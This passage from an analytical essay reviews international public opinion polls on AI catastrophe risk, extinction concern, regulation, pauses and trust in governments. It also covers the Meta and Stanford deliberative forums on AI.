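In the lower two rows, longer lives matter far more than money. Even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk because the well-being it brings has a ceiling, while the value of extra years of life has no such limit. Bostrom concludes from such considerations that people now alive should often accept even high probabilities of catastrophe.

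This is a serious argument for accepting risk, but the benefits item gives it little support. Few respondents who praise the products they know are likely to be thinking of a 200-year life. People in poor countries also die of many diseases that doctors can already treat, and the formula shouldn't count lives that existing medicines could save as a benefit of advanced AI.

Caring about a child can lower the risk a person finds acceptable. Suppose the average American values her child's life as much as her own, and the child would die in a catastrophe but gain nothing from AI. Under the first utility function, the utility at stake rises from 6 to 12 while the gain from doubling her own consumption stays at 0.5, so her break-even risk falls from 7.7% to 4%. If the child's consumption also doubles, the break-even risk returns to 7.7%. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom accepts that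 people want happy lives for their children, which is a reason to wait longer, but adds that they may also want this for their ageing parents, which is a reason to move faster.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's case of unlimited consumption with a risk-aversion parameter of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because ordinary growth would eventually make later generations rich anyway and extinction would prevent them from existing. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all those generations would live longer too. Jones's calculation is for a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. A respondent thinking about her grandchildren is unlikely to reason this way, and she may find it strange to accept on their behalf a 91% chance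 that they never exist.

Jones also acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse and would therefore accept less risk than he calculates. The formula leaves out the loss of a language, a religion or a country, which some people might mind more than their own deaths.

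It also does not allow for waiting. Jones observes that it may be best to delay using AI while safety research can still reduce the danger. A person might accept a 5% risk if the only alternative were never having advanced AI, but refuse it if ten more years of research could reduce the risk to 1%.

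## Surveys that ask about catastrophe directly

Jones's formulas give the risk that people ought to accept if they value money and life in a certain way. To find out what people do think, pollsters have to mention catastrophe, and few international pollsters have done so. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, includes a group of 124 questions about AI's general risks and benefits that covers 37 countries. Its four groups on extinction, catastrophe and loss of control contain 33 questions in total, and no group covers more than ten countries.

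Most polls that mention extinction come from rich countries. Around half of people there agree that preventing it should be a global priority. No more than about one in six count AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, but people who don't can still consider prevention a priority.

### How one person can look alarmed and calm

Suppose a woman in Lyon thinks that AI has a 3% chance of ending humanity this century. She puts nuclear war at 10%, climate change at 6% and a pandemic at 4%. She would say yes to a pollster who asked whether AI could cause human extinction, but no to one who asked whether it was likely to. She might well call herself worried, because 3% is a high chance of everyone she knows dying, and she would probably want governments to work on the problem. But she would leave AI off a list of the three most likely causes of extinction.

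Suppose a respondent in France thinks AI could cause human extinction but considers three other causes likelier. If everyone in France agreed with her, 100% would answer yes when asked whether AI could cause extinction, and 0% would name AI when asked for the three likeliest causes. A ranking also shows only how AI compares with other dangers. If she thought all four risks were ten times smaller, she would still name the same three causes.

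### Extinction as a global priority

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, a British government body commissioned Deltapoll to interview about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports the results. Respondents said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement to that effect in May. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country.

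At least 47% of Germans and 31% of South Koreans therefore took neither side. Among those who took a side, at least 75% of Germans and 81% of South Koreans agreed. The two publics may differ more in how many people have a view on extinction than in what those views are.

People can agree with the statement without being very alarmed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably agree, and so could someone who tends to agree with survey statements in general. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may also lead people who have never considered the matter to think the danger is well established. The result is better evidence that few people dismiss the risk than that half of them expect extinction.

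In nearly all of the nine countries surveyed, more than half of respondents said they were worried about humans losing control of AI. Majorities in nearly all of the countries also said they were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, so some respondents may worry about any danger a pollster describes.

The eight non-developer countries in this survey have about 500 million people, or 8% of everyone outside the United States and China. The share of people in all non-developer countries who agree with the statement could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 97%.

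### AI among the causes of extinction

People appear much less alarmed by AI when they have to compare it with other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*.

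The list itself could affect such a result by reminding people of dangers they would not have thought of. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) avoids this problem by asking people in the United Kingdom to name, unprompted, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters (10%). Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%.

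Two polls of the same public can produce very different results, as they did in Canada. In September 2025, 50% of Canadians called AI a threat to humanity and 37% called it an opportunity, according to Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025). A month earlier, at most 16% of Canadians in YouGov's poll had put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction.

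The change in wording probably explains most of this. A Canadian who worries that AI will take jobs and fill the internet with lies could fairly call it a threat to humanity without expecting it to kill anyone. Respondents also had to choose between "threat" and "opportunity" or say they weren't sure, so a mild pessimist and someone who expects extinction would both have chosen "threat".

### Americans who expect extinction but vote on other issues

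American opinion isn't evidence for or against the critics' claim. But American pollsters have asked how likely extinction is, and the answers show that people's beliefs about this may have little effect on what they care about.

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted in late May and early June 2026. Of the respondents, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents expected extinction and did not name AI.

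Only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and named it as a top issue. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger, but people who expected extinction seem to have been barely more likely than others to treat AI as a political priority.

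Voters may be indifferent, or they may name issues they expect politicians to act on and see no party offering to prevent extinction. Some of the 27% may also have agreed that a frightening thing sounds likely without holding a real opinion, and then forgotten about it. The research group AI Impacts reviewed earlier American polls and warns that answers about the risk of extinction by 2100 are very sensitive to how the pollster frames the question. It also found that most Americans agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, while fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue.

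Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject to focus on when talking to the public about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for discussing harms that affect people's daily lives, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), drawing on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, likewise emphasises personal worries, including the erosion of relationships.

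### Polls that include China, India and Africa

Four international surveys cover both rich and middle-income countries and ask about AI as a danger or about trust in superintelligence. None includes a low-income country, and none mentions extinction in its main question about AI. The four are the Public First poll that GZERO Media reported; the *Future Risks Report* (2025) from the French insurer AXA, for which Ipsos surveyed the public; the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026); and a study of trust by Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) in *Click, Trust, Rule*.

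| Survey | Sample | Middle-income countries | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, reported by GZERO Media | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Vietnam | Whether AI development is a top concern for the next five years |
| AXA | 23,000 people in 18 countries and territories, online | Brazil, China, Egypt, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Türkiye | Which five of 25 risks matter most, one of them "AI and big data" |
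| Munich Security Conference | 11,099 people in 11 countries, online | Brazil, China, India, South Africa | How serious 32 risks are for their own country, one of them "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" |
| Hampson and colleagues | 13,515 people in 16 countries, online | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, South Africa | Whether they trust several kinds of AI, including superintelligence |

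Public First's 15-country survey has the most suggestive results. Just over a third of respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns, more than chose immigration, energy security or rivalry between major powers. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". But GZERO Media reports these results for all 15 countries combined, so they don't show whether fear of losing control is as common in Nigeria and Vietnam, where people were most positive about AI, as in Canada.

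AXA's respondents ranked their top five risks, and AXA gave five points to a first choice, four to a second and so on. In 2025, "AI and big data" came 7th of the 25 risks among the public. In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), it came second, behind climate change. By then AXA had shortened the list to 20 risks and was surveying 19 countries, so part of the rise may come from those changes. A small change in points can also move a risk several places if the risks in the middle of the ranking have similar scores.

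It isn't clear how many of these people had catastrophe in mind. Among members of the public who chose AI in 2025, half said their main fear was advanced AI threatening human interests or violating human rights. That answer could refer to a machine takeover or to police facial recognition. Only 5% were mainly worried about the gap in AI investment between regions, although that gap is central to the critics' argument.

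The Munich Security Index combines five scores for each risk: its overall size, how soon it might happen, how much damage it would do, whether it is growing, and how unprepared the country is. Concern about AI grew relative to other risks between 2021 and 2025. AI rose 12 places in the combined ranking of the G7 countries and 5 places in the combined ranking of Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

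An index of this kind is a poor measure of catastrophe risk. Suppose a respondent gives an AI disaster the maximum damage score of 10 but doesn't expect it for more than 30 years. The disaster gets about 11 out of 20 points on the damage and timing questions, while a trade war that has already begun, with a damage score of 5, gets 15. Because the damage scale stops at 10, the destruction of a whole country can score only twice as high on damage as that trade war.

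The scores are also hard to compare across countries. In China, the highest-rated risk scored 38 out of 100, compared with 53 in India, 74 in South Africa and 78 in Brazil. A score of 38 would be among the lowest in Brazil. Chinese respondents may feel safer than Brazilians, use the scale differently or be reluctant to suggest that their government has left them exposed. The Munich Security Conference itself advises caution about the Chinese results. A low score for AI in China is therefore weak evidence that people there consider AI safe.

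### Trust in superintelligence

Between February and March 2025, Hampson and colleagues asked people in seven middle-income countries as well as nine rich ones about superintelligence. They described three kinds of AI and asked how much people trusted each: narrow AI, which performs specific tasks; artificial general intelligence, which performs most tasks about as well as a human; and superintelligence, which surpasses humans at nearly everything.

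| Kind of AI | Trust it |
|---|---|
| AI overall | 52% |
| Narrow AI | 51% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 46% |
| Superintelligence | 40% |

Trust in AI overall was almost identical to trust in narrow AI, as we would expect if people who hear "AI" think of translation apps and spam filters. This supports the suspicion that answers to general questions, including the Ipsos benefits item, are weak evidence of how people view more powerful systems.

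*Ipsos Global Survey* (2025), a commentary on the results, suggests that terms such as "superintelligence" call up dystopian images of uncontrollable machines. But the drop is only 12 points, and 40% is a high level of trust in something that doesn't exist yet. The description given to respondents also didn't mention any danger. People who say they trust superintelligence might mean that they expect its answers to be accurate, and they could still fear what it might do.

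Trust in AI overall was 76% in Kenya and South Africa, 59% in Latin America, 57% in Asia and the Pacific, 41% in Europe and 31% in North America. The figure for superintelligence combines all 16 countries. If trust in superintelligence were 12 points lower than trust in AI overall everywhere, it would still be 64% in Kenya and South Africa among the internet users Ipsos reached. The drop there could also be much larger, since trust started higher.

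Another question in the 2025 survey asked whether AI would increase or reduce the control people have over their own lives; 31% chose each answer and 39% expected no effect. In the 2023 survey of nine countries, eight of which also took part in 2025, most people in nearly every country worried about humans losing control of AI. The two results are compatible because the questions concern different kinds of control. A person can expect AI to help her organise her week and still fear that nobody will be able to switch it off.

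### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

None of these surveys asks people for their break-even risk, the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept, so they provide no figure for it in any country. Ready Research sorts its questions into 37 groups, and none of them covers break-even risk.

Such a figure would be hard to obtain. Many people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and few have any feeling for the difference between 1% and 0.1%. The answer options would also influence the result. A respondent who picked something in the middle would seem far more cautious if the options ran from one in a million to 1% than if they ran from 1% to 50%. Some people would insist on zero because naming any number feels like giving permission, even though they accept a small chance of death whenever they cross a road.

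Pollsters could avoid part of this difficulty by asking the same people two easier questions, how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether companies should go ahead. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and says yes must have a break-even risk of at least 10%. Someone who puts it at 1% and says no must have a break-even risk below 1%, if the danger is their reason for refusing. These answers only set a limit on each person's break-even risk, but enough of them would show whether Nigerians accept more risk than Germans or merely see less of it.

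Jain's American results don't show that voters who expect extinction but name other issues have accepted the risk, because those voters never said that they wanted AI development to continue.

Questions about catastrophe could appear in an existing regular poll. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes a survey, repeated every other month, of a sample meant to represent the whole world. The survey's headline findings for 2025 were on other topics. For example, two thirds of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, and a third think their AI might be conscious.

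### Whether optimistic countries are less concerned

The nine-country survey of 2023 allows a rough test of whether people in more optimistic countries are less concerned about extinction, because it also asked whether AI has more benefits or more risks. More people chose benefits than risks in Italy, Singapore and South Korea, and more chose risks in the other six countries.

South Korea, one of the three hopeful countries, had the highest agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority. Germany, where more people saw risks than benefits, had the lowest. Ipsos also found that South Koreans were much more positive than Germans about AI products that year, but almost equally nervous.

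Data from two countries can't establish a correlation, and South Koreans may have been readier to agree with the statement. But the result is the opposite of what we would expect from indifference. This may be because people who expect AI to become very powerful expect both greater benefits and greater harms from it. A Korean engineer who thinks AI will transform medicine has more reason to take extinction seriously than a German who thinks it is little more than a search engine.

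In YouGov's poll, optimism about AI appears at most weakly related to concern that it will cause extinction. In Spain, 49% thought that AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 25% to 28% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. The share who put AI among the likeliest causes of extinction varied by only 7 points across the nine countries. Even if Spain had the lowest share and one of the English-speaking countries the highest, they would differ by 7 points in concern about extinction but by more than 20 in optimism.

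For lower-income countries, the evidence is thinner and concerns AI risk in general. Alongside its 2025 poll of the public, AXA surveyed 3,595 "experts", 82% of whom were its own employees. It lists Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico as the countries most concerned about AI and big data. All three scored above average on that year's Ipsos benefits item, Indonesia far above. Insurance staff are an unusual sample because their work involves thinking about risk, but this is true of AXA's staff in every country, so it does not by itself explain the differences between countries.

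## Support for regulation, slower development and international rules

Few international pollsters ask about catastrophe, but several ask what governments should do about AI. People in both rich and poor countries want AI regulated, and when asked to choose between safety and innovation, they usually choose safety. That preference is weakest in China and India. Pollsters have rarely told people what they would have to give up for safety.

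### What people mean by regulation

The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 70% of respondents across 47 countries in the Melbourne and KPMG study thought AI regulation was needed. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 43% considered current regulation adequate. At least 13% must therefore think both that AI needs regulation and that the existing rules are good enough. The 70% also includes people with very different wishes, since someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to halt the training of new models would both say that AI needs regulation.

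Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about specific kinds of regulation. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, using online panels from Dynata, which also supplied the Melbourne respondents. They first asked how much people agreed that "AI requires regulation", and support was substantial in every country.

Respondents then took part in a conjoint experiment, choosing between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal covered AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices without asking them to explain themselves.

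A proposal's purpose had the largest effect on people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen the safety proposal over the innovation proposal by roughly 61% to 39%.

Respondents also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale. People who say that AI needs regulation may therefore be happy with rules meant to help companies innovate, so a figure like the Melbourne study's 70% is weak evidence that people want to hold AI back.

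### Whether optimistic publics want less regulation

The next table compares Lundgren and Tallberg's results with the share of people in the Melbourne study who thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

| Country | Benefits outweigh risks (Melbourne) | Support for regulation | Preference for safety over innovation | Who should make the rules | Level of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69% | Among the highest | Not significant | Government | National |
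| India | 55% | Among the lowest | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Over 50% | Among the lowest | Moderate | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | 44% | Middle | Moderate | Firms, slightly | International |
| Germany | 37% | Middle | Strong | Government | International |
| United Kingdom | 37% | Among the highest | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 35% | Among the highest | Strong | Government | No clear preference |

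Outside China, the countries more optimistic about AI support regulation less. Chinese respondents are the most optimistic but also among the strongest supporters of regulation, perhaps partly because the Chinese state already directs AI development and agreeing with the state is the safe answer. When people have to choose between safety and innovation, the preference for safety weakens steadily across countries as optimism rises, and China fits this pattern too.

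Individuals differed in the same way. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than other respondents did. Optimism is therefore associated with less demand for caution, although no country preferred innovation to safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey covers only seven countries, and any claim about most people depends far more on India than on the others. About 29% of people outside the United States and China live in the five non-developer countries surveyed, and more than three quarters of them live in India. The overall result gives each country similar weight, so it overstates how strongly people across those five countries prefer safety.

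The Indian result may be too low. Respondents who had a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job preferred safety less strongly than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas for education, but an online panel in India probably still has too many such people and too few farm labourers.

### Two readings of wanting both AI and rules

Many people expect AI to do more good than harm and also want it regulated. Critics of the AI industry can say that these people accept AI only if someone controls it. Defenders can reply that people naturally favour regulation because it seems to have no drawbacks.

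The two readings differ over what people would choose if they couldn't have regulated AI. Suppose two women in São Paulo both want advanced AI with strict safety rules. If the rules proved impossible to enforce, one would still want the technology and the other would rather go without it. Only the second accepts AI on condition that it is controlled. Both would tell a pollster that AI needs regulation, and both would choose regulated AI over unregulated AI or a ban. A pollster could tell them apart only by asking them to choose between unregulated AI and a ban.

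Respondents in the experiment preferred safety in all three areas, even though they had to give up support for innovation to get it. This included warfare, where Lundgren and Tallberg had just told them that AI could bring a battlefield advantage. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the view that people back safety only because it seems to require no trade-off.

But "innovation" is vague, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not specify how much income people would lose by giving it up. A more precise question would give an amount. To use invented figures, if AI would add one percentage point a year to growth and a five-year pause would delay this, incomes would end up about 5% lower than otherwise. A Brazilian who would have earned 3,000 reais a month would earn 150 less, a loss she could weigh against her rent.

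American pollsters have come closer to stating the drawbacks of regulation. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, presented 1,007 likely voters with a proposal for regulation and the arguments against it. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters still preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. However, hearing a counterargument is easier than living with a policy's drawbacks, and the sponsor's interest in AI safety is a reason for some caution.

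The drawback of regulating or slowing AI that American politicians mention most is falling behind China. In October 2026, about eight in ten American adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half gave the same importance to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People rated each goal separately, and at least about a quarter must have rated both as highly important. The poll doesn't show which goal those people would choose if the two conflicted.

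The conditional reading is therefore more plausible for Britain, Germany and the United States than for India or China, where people's preference for safety is much weaker when the alternative is innovation. Even in the first three countries, preferring safer AI does not mean wanting no AI.

### Slower development, a pause or a ban

In the same AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

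Support for a ban depends heavily on which alternatives respondents are offered. Support averages 63% across the five questions about banning superintelligence in Ready Research's database, all from one country. Yet only 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban.

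These questions differ, and a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe is milder than a permanent one. Still, a campaigner who cites the 63% and a company that cites the 21% could both be quoting their polls accurately. Many people seem to support a ban when the question offers no other protection, but prefer standards when those are also an option. Some of them may assume that standards would work. If they learned that nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe, they might choose differently, because they would then see little difference between standards and a ban.

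Outside the United States, the evidence on a pause comes from rich Western countries. Irta-fax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that about half of respondents in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States think developers should pause work on more powerful AI systems to reduce possible risks. That description includes the reason for a pause but not its drawbacks. The five countries polled besides the United States have about 5% of the population outside the two main AI developers, the United States and China.

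A larger survey by the pollster Mandate covers nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, but it too is limited to the United States, Britain and continental Europe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* uses the survey to argue that European opinion is less extreme than the public debate.

Pollsters have asked Nigerians and Indonesians whether AI products excite them, but apparently not whether companies should stop building more powerful ones or whether there should be an international treaty on AI. Ready Research lists four questions about a treaty, again all from one country, with average support of 60%. It lists ten questions about international governance in general, which cover ten countries and have average support of 62%.

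Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is a partial substitute, since it included Brazil, India and South Africa. People in all five non-developer countries preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This is one of the few results that divide countries along the same line as the critics' claim. The preference for international rules makes sense if people in non-developer countries realise that their own parliaments can do little about models trained in the United States or China.

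But across all seven countries, respondents chose the proposal with international rules only about 53% of the time when the two proposals differed on this point. The preference was strongest for military AI. Regulating AI "at the international level" also doesn't necessarily mean limiting how powerful it may become, since the phrase could equally describe an international agreement on common technical standards.

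### Trust in governments at home and abroad

In 2025, Pew asked how much people trusted each of four authorities "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table uses data from Poushter and colleagues to show the shares with a lot of trust or some trust. The last two rows weight the 24 non-developer countries by population.

| | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
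|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
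| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| Weighted by population | 70% | 47% | 53% | 35% |
| Weighted, without India | 53% | 50% | 45% | 41% |

In 17 of the 24 non-developer countries, more people trust their own country to regulate AI than trust the United States, and in 20 of the 24, more trust their own country than trust China. But a government can regulate how people use AI at home without having any say over how foreign companies build it. The Indian government could ban an American chatbot from Indian schools and banks, but it can't order a company in San Francisco to stop training its next model. If that model caused a catastrophe, India's rules on chatbots wouldn't protect anyone. So the nearly nine in ten Indians who trust their own country to regulate AI have not expressed confidence in the people who control how those models are built.

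Pew's question is also about regulating the *use* of AI. A respondent could think the United States is capable of punishing online fraud and still doubt that it would stop its own companies from taking a reckless risk.

However, distrust of the United States and China is less widespread than the medians suggest. Pew's 2025 medians show much more trust in the European Union than in the United States, but weighting countries by population reverses the order because of India. Nigerians and Kenyans trust both the United States and China more than their own countries. The figures imply that at least 58% of Nigerians trust both, and Nigeria is the only surveyed country where they imply a majority does.

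Nigerians are also far more confident in American regulation than Americans are (79% against 44%). Stanford HAI reports Ipsos figures in which only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Americans have more experience of their government than Nigerians do, so their doubts deserve some weight.

People's trust in another country to regulate AI seems to reflect what they think of that country in general. In Türkiye, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trust the United States to do so, compared with 15% on the left. Few of these people are likely to have studied American AI policy, and their trust could change with the next president.

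The newest Pew survey suggests that trust in China is fairly strong in poorer countries. The News International reports that a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trust China, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. More people trusted China than either of the others in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. These results aren't evidence of a trend, because the countries differ from those in the 2025 table.

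Trusting a government to regulate AI also differs from trusting the companies that make it. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that people trust AI's makers even less than AI itself. By contrast, Edelman found in 2025 that many more people trusted the technology sector than trusted AI, but that sector includes firms that make phones and office software.

Brazilians slightly prefer AI rules written by technology firms to rules written by their government. This may reflect distrust of the government more than confidence in the firms, since only 36% of Brazilians trust their country to regulate AI. The preference doesn't show that they would trust either with their lives.

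## What people say after information and deliberation

When Pew asked Kenyans and Indonesians how they felt about AI, most of those who had never heard of it still gave an answer. Such answers are weak evidence of what people would think if they knew more. To find out, researchers can survey a sample of the public before and after bringing them together to learn about AI, or show people an argument and see whether their answers change.

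### Opinions about things people don't know

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a survey that had asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Their answers differed about as much over two years as over four. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the answers should have differed more over the longer period. Converse concluded that some people had a firm view throughout and that the rest answered more or less at random each time.

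A steady national average doesn't prove that individuals have steady opinions. Suppose half of a country's respondents have a firm view of AI, and 70% of them are favourable. The other half answer at random, so 50% of them sound favourable. A poll would show 60% in favour, and so would a second poll of the same people, although a quarter of them would have switched sides. However, Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that even people who have opinions can give changing answers when the questions are vague.

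George Bishop and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act, an invented law. About a third gave an opinion, but fewer than a tenth did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Pollsters rarely ask people whether they have an opinion about AI before asking what it is.

These answers can be meaningful. In the late 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about real but obscure bills, including a Monetary Control Act. They concluded that people guessed what a bill was for, often wrongly, and then gave opinions that made sense given their guess. Similarly, a Kenyan who has just heard for the first time that AI can recognise speech may answer questions about AI as she would about mobile phones.

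### Values without technical knowledge

People can also have firm views about danger and progress without knowing how AI works, just as juries decide whether a driver was reckless without knowing how to build a car. A farmer who has never heard of a chatbot may be sure that no foreign company should risk her children's lives, or that a cure for malaria would be worth some danger. She would need experts to tell her how likely a catastrophe is, and they disagree, but she can judge as well as they can how much risk is worth taking.

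This is a good reason not to dismiss people who know little about AI. But it doesn't make existing polls more informative, because their questions are about AI products, not those values. General values may also be too vague to settle whether a 1% risk is acceptable if a 0.1% risk is.

It is also unclear whether people draw on such values when they answer. If they did, their view of science should predict their view of AI. In the World Values Survey data, it did in most countries, but hardly at all in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

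### Meta's 2023 forum

In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s, people learn about an issue before giving their final answers. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people, describes the steps. Organisers first question a random, representative sample. Participants then read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the original questions again. Average opinions often change substantially.

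Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has held several deliberations on AI with technology companies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a weekend of online discussions in October 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was a partner in the project and chose the countries. The control group answered both surveys but did not join the discussions.

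| Country | Participants | Control group | AI has a positive impact, before | After | Had used a chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| United States | 393 | 238 | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Participants in all four countries became more positive about AI after learning more about it. Brazilians and Americans moved by almost the same amount, so Brazilians remained 27 or 28 points more positive.

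The discussions may not have caused the change. Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group only on the policy proposals, not on this question. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, and may have been swayed more by liking the product than by any argument.

The evidence on the proposals is better. For each of 36 proposals in four countries, the change among participants can be compared with the change in the control group. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 are statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. In all four countries, participants turned against chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them. But compared with their control groups, Brazilians became less willing to let chatbots present the views of international organisations where these conflict with local ones, while Spaniards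 became more willing.

Even significant results need careful interpretation. The largest effect in Germany, about 1 point on a scale with a midpoint of 5, concerned whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Support rose by 0.5 points among participants and fell by 0.5 in the control group, which received no new information. Half of the apparent effect of deliberation therefore comes from an unexplained change among people who did not deliberate.

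Some of the new opinions came from people who previously had none. Before the discussions, 14% of German participants did not know whether chatbots meant for information should prioritize predictable answers. Afterwards, only 3% did not know. Agreement rose from 63% to 75%, while disagreement hardly changed.

Chang and colleagues write that their results apply to the general population of each country, which seems too strong. YouGov recruited the participants from its online panels and interviewed about 16,000 people to obtain 1,545 who attended and answered both surveys. Of the Brazilian participants, 62% had already used a chatbot in 2023, yet in Pew's survey more than a year later, 30% of Brazilian adults had heard nothing about AI. The forum therefore provides very little evidence about the views of people who have heard nothing about AI.

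Participants discussed which sources chatbots should use, what they should remember, whether they may tell offensive jokes and whether people should be able to have romances with them. The agenda did not include catastrophe. Meta had announced the forum in June 2023, weeks after the heads of other AI companies signed the statement on extinction. In the announcement, *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Clegg (2023) gave the "hyperbole" in the AI debate as a reason for companies to involve the public.

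### Forums in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a second forum on AI in October 2024, this time in five countries where online surveys usually find optimism. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants and a control group of 1,033. With fewer than 180 participants per country on average, a percentage for one country has a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

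CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants in several of these already favourable countries also saw considerably more benefit in AI after deliberating. More of them agreed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for the user) save companies time and make people more creative, and fewer found proactive agents intrusive.

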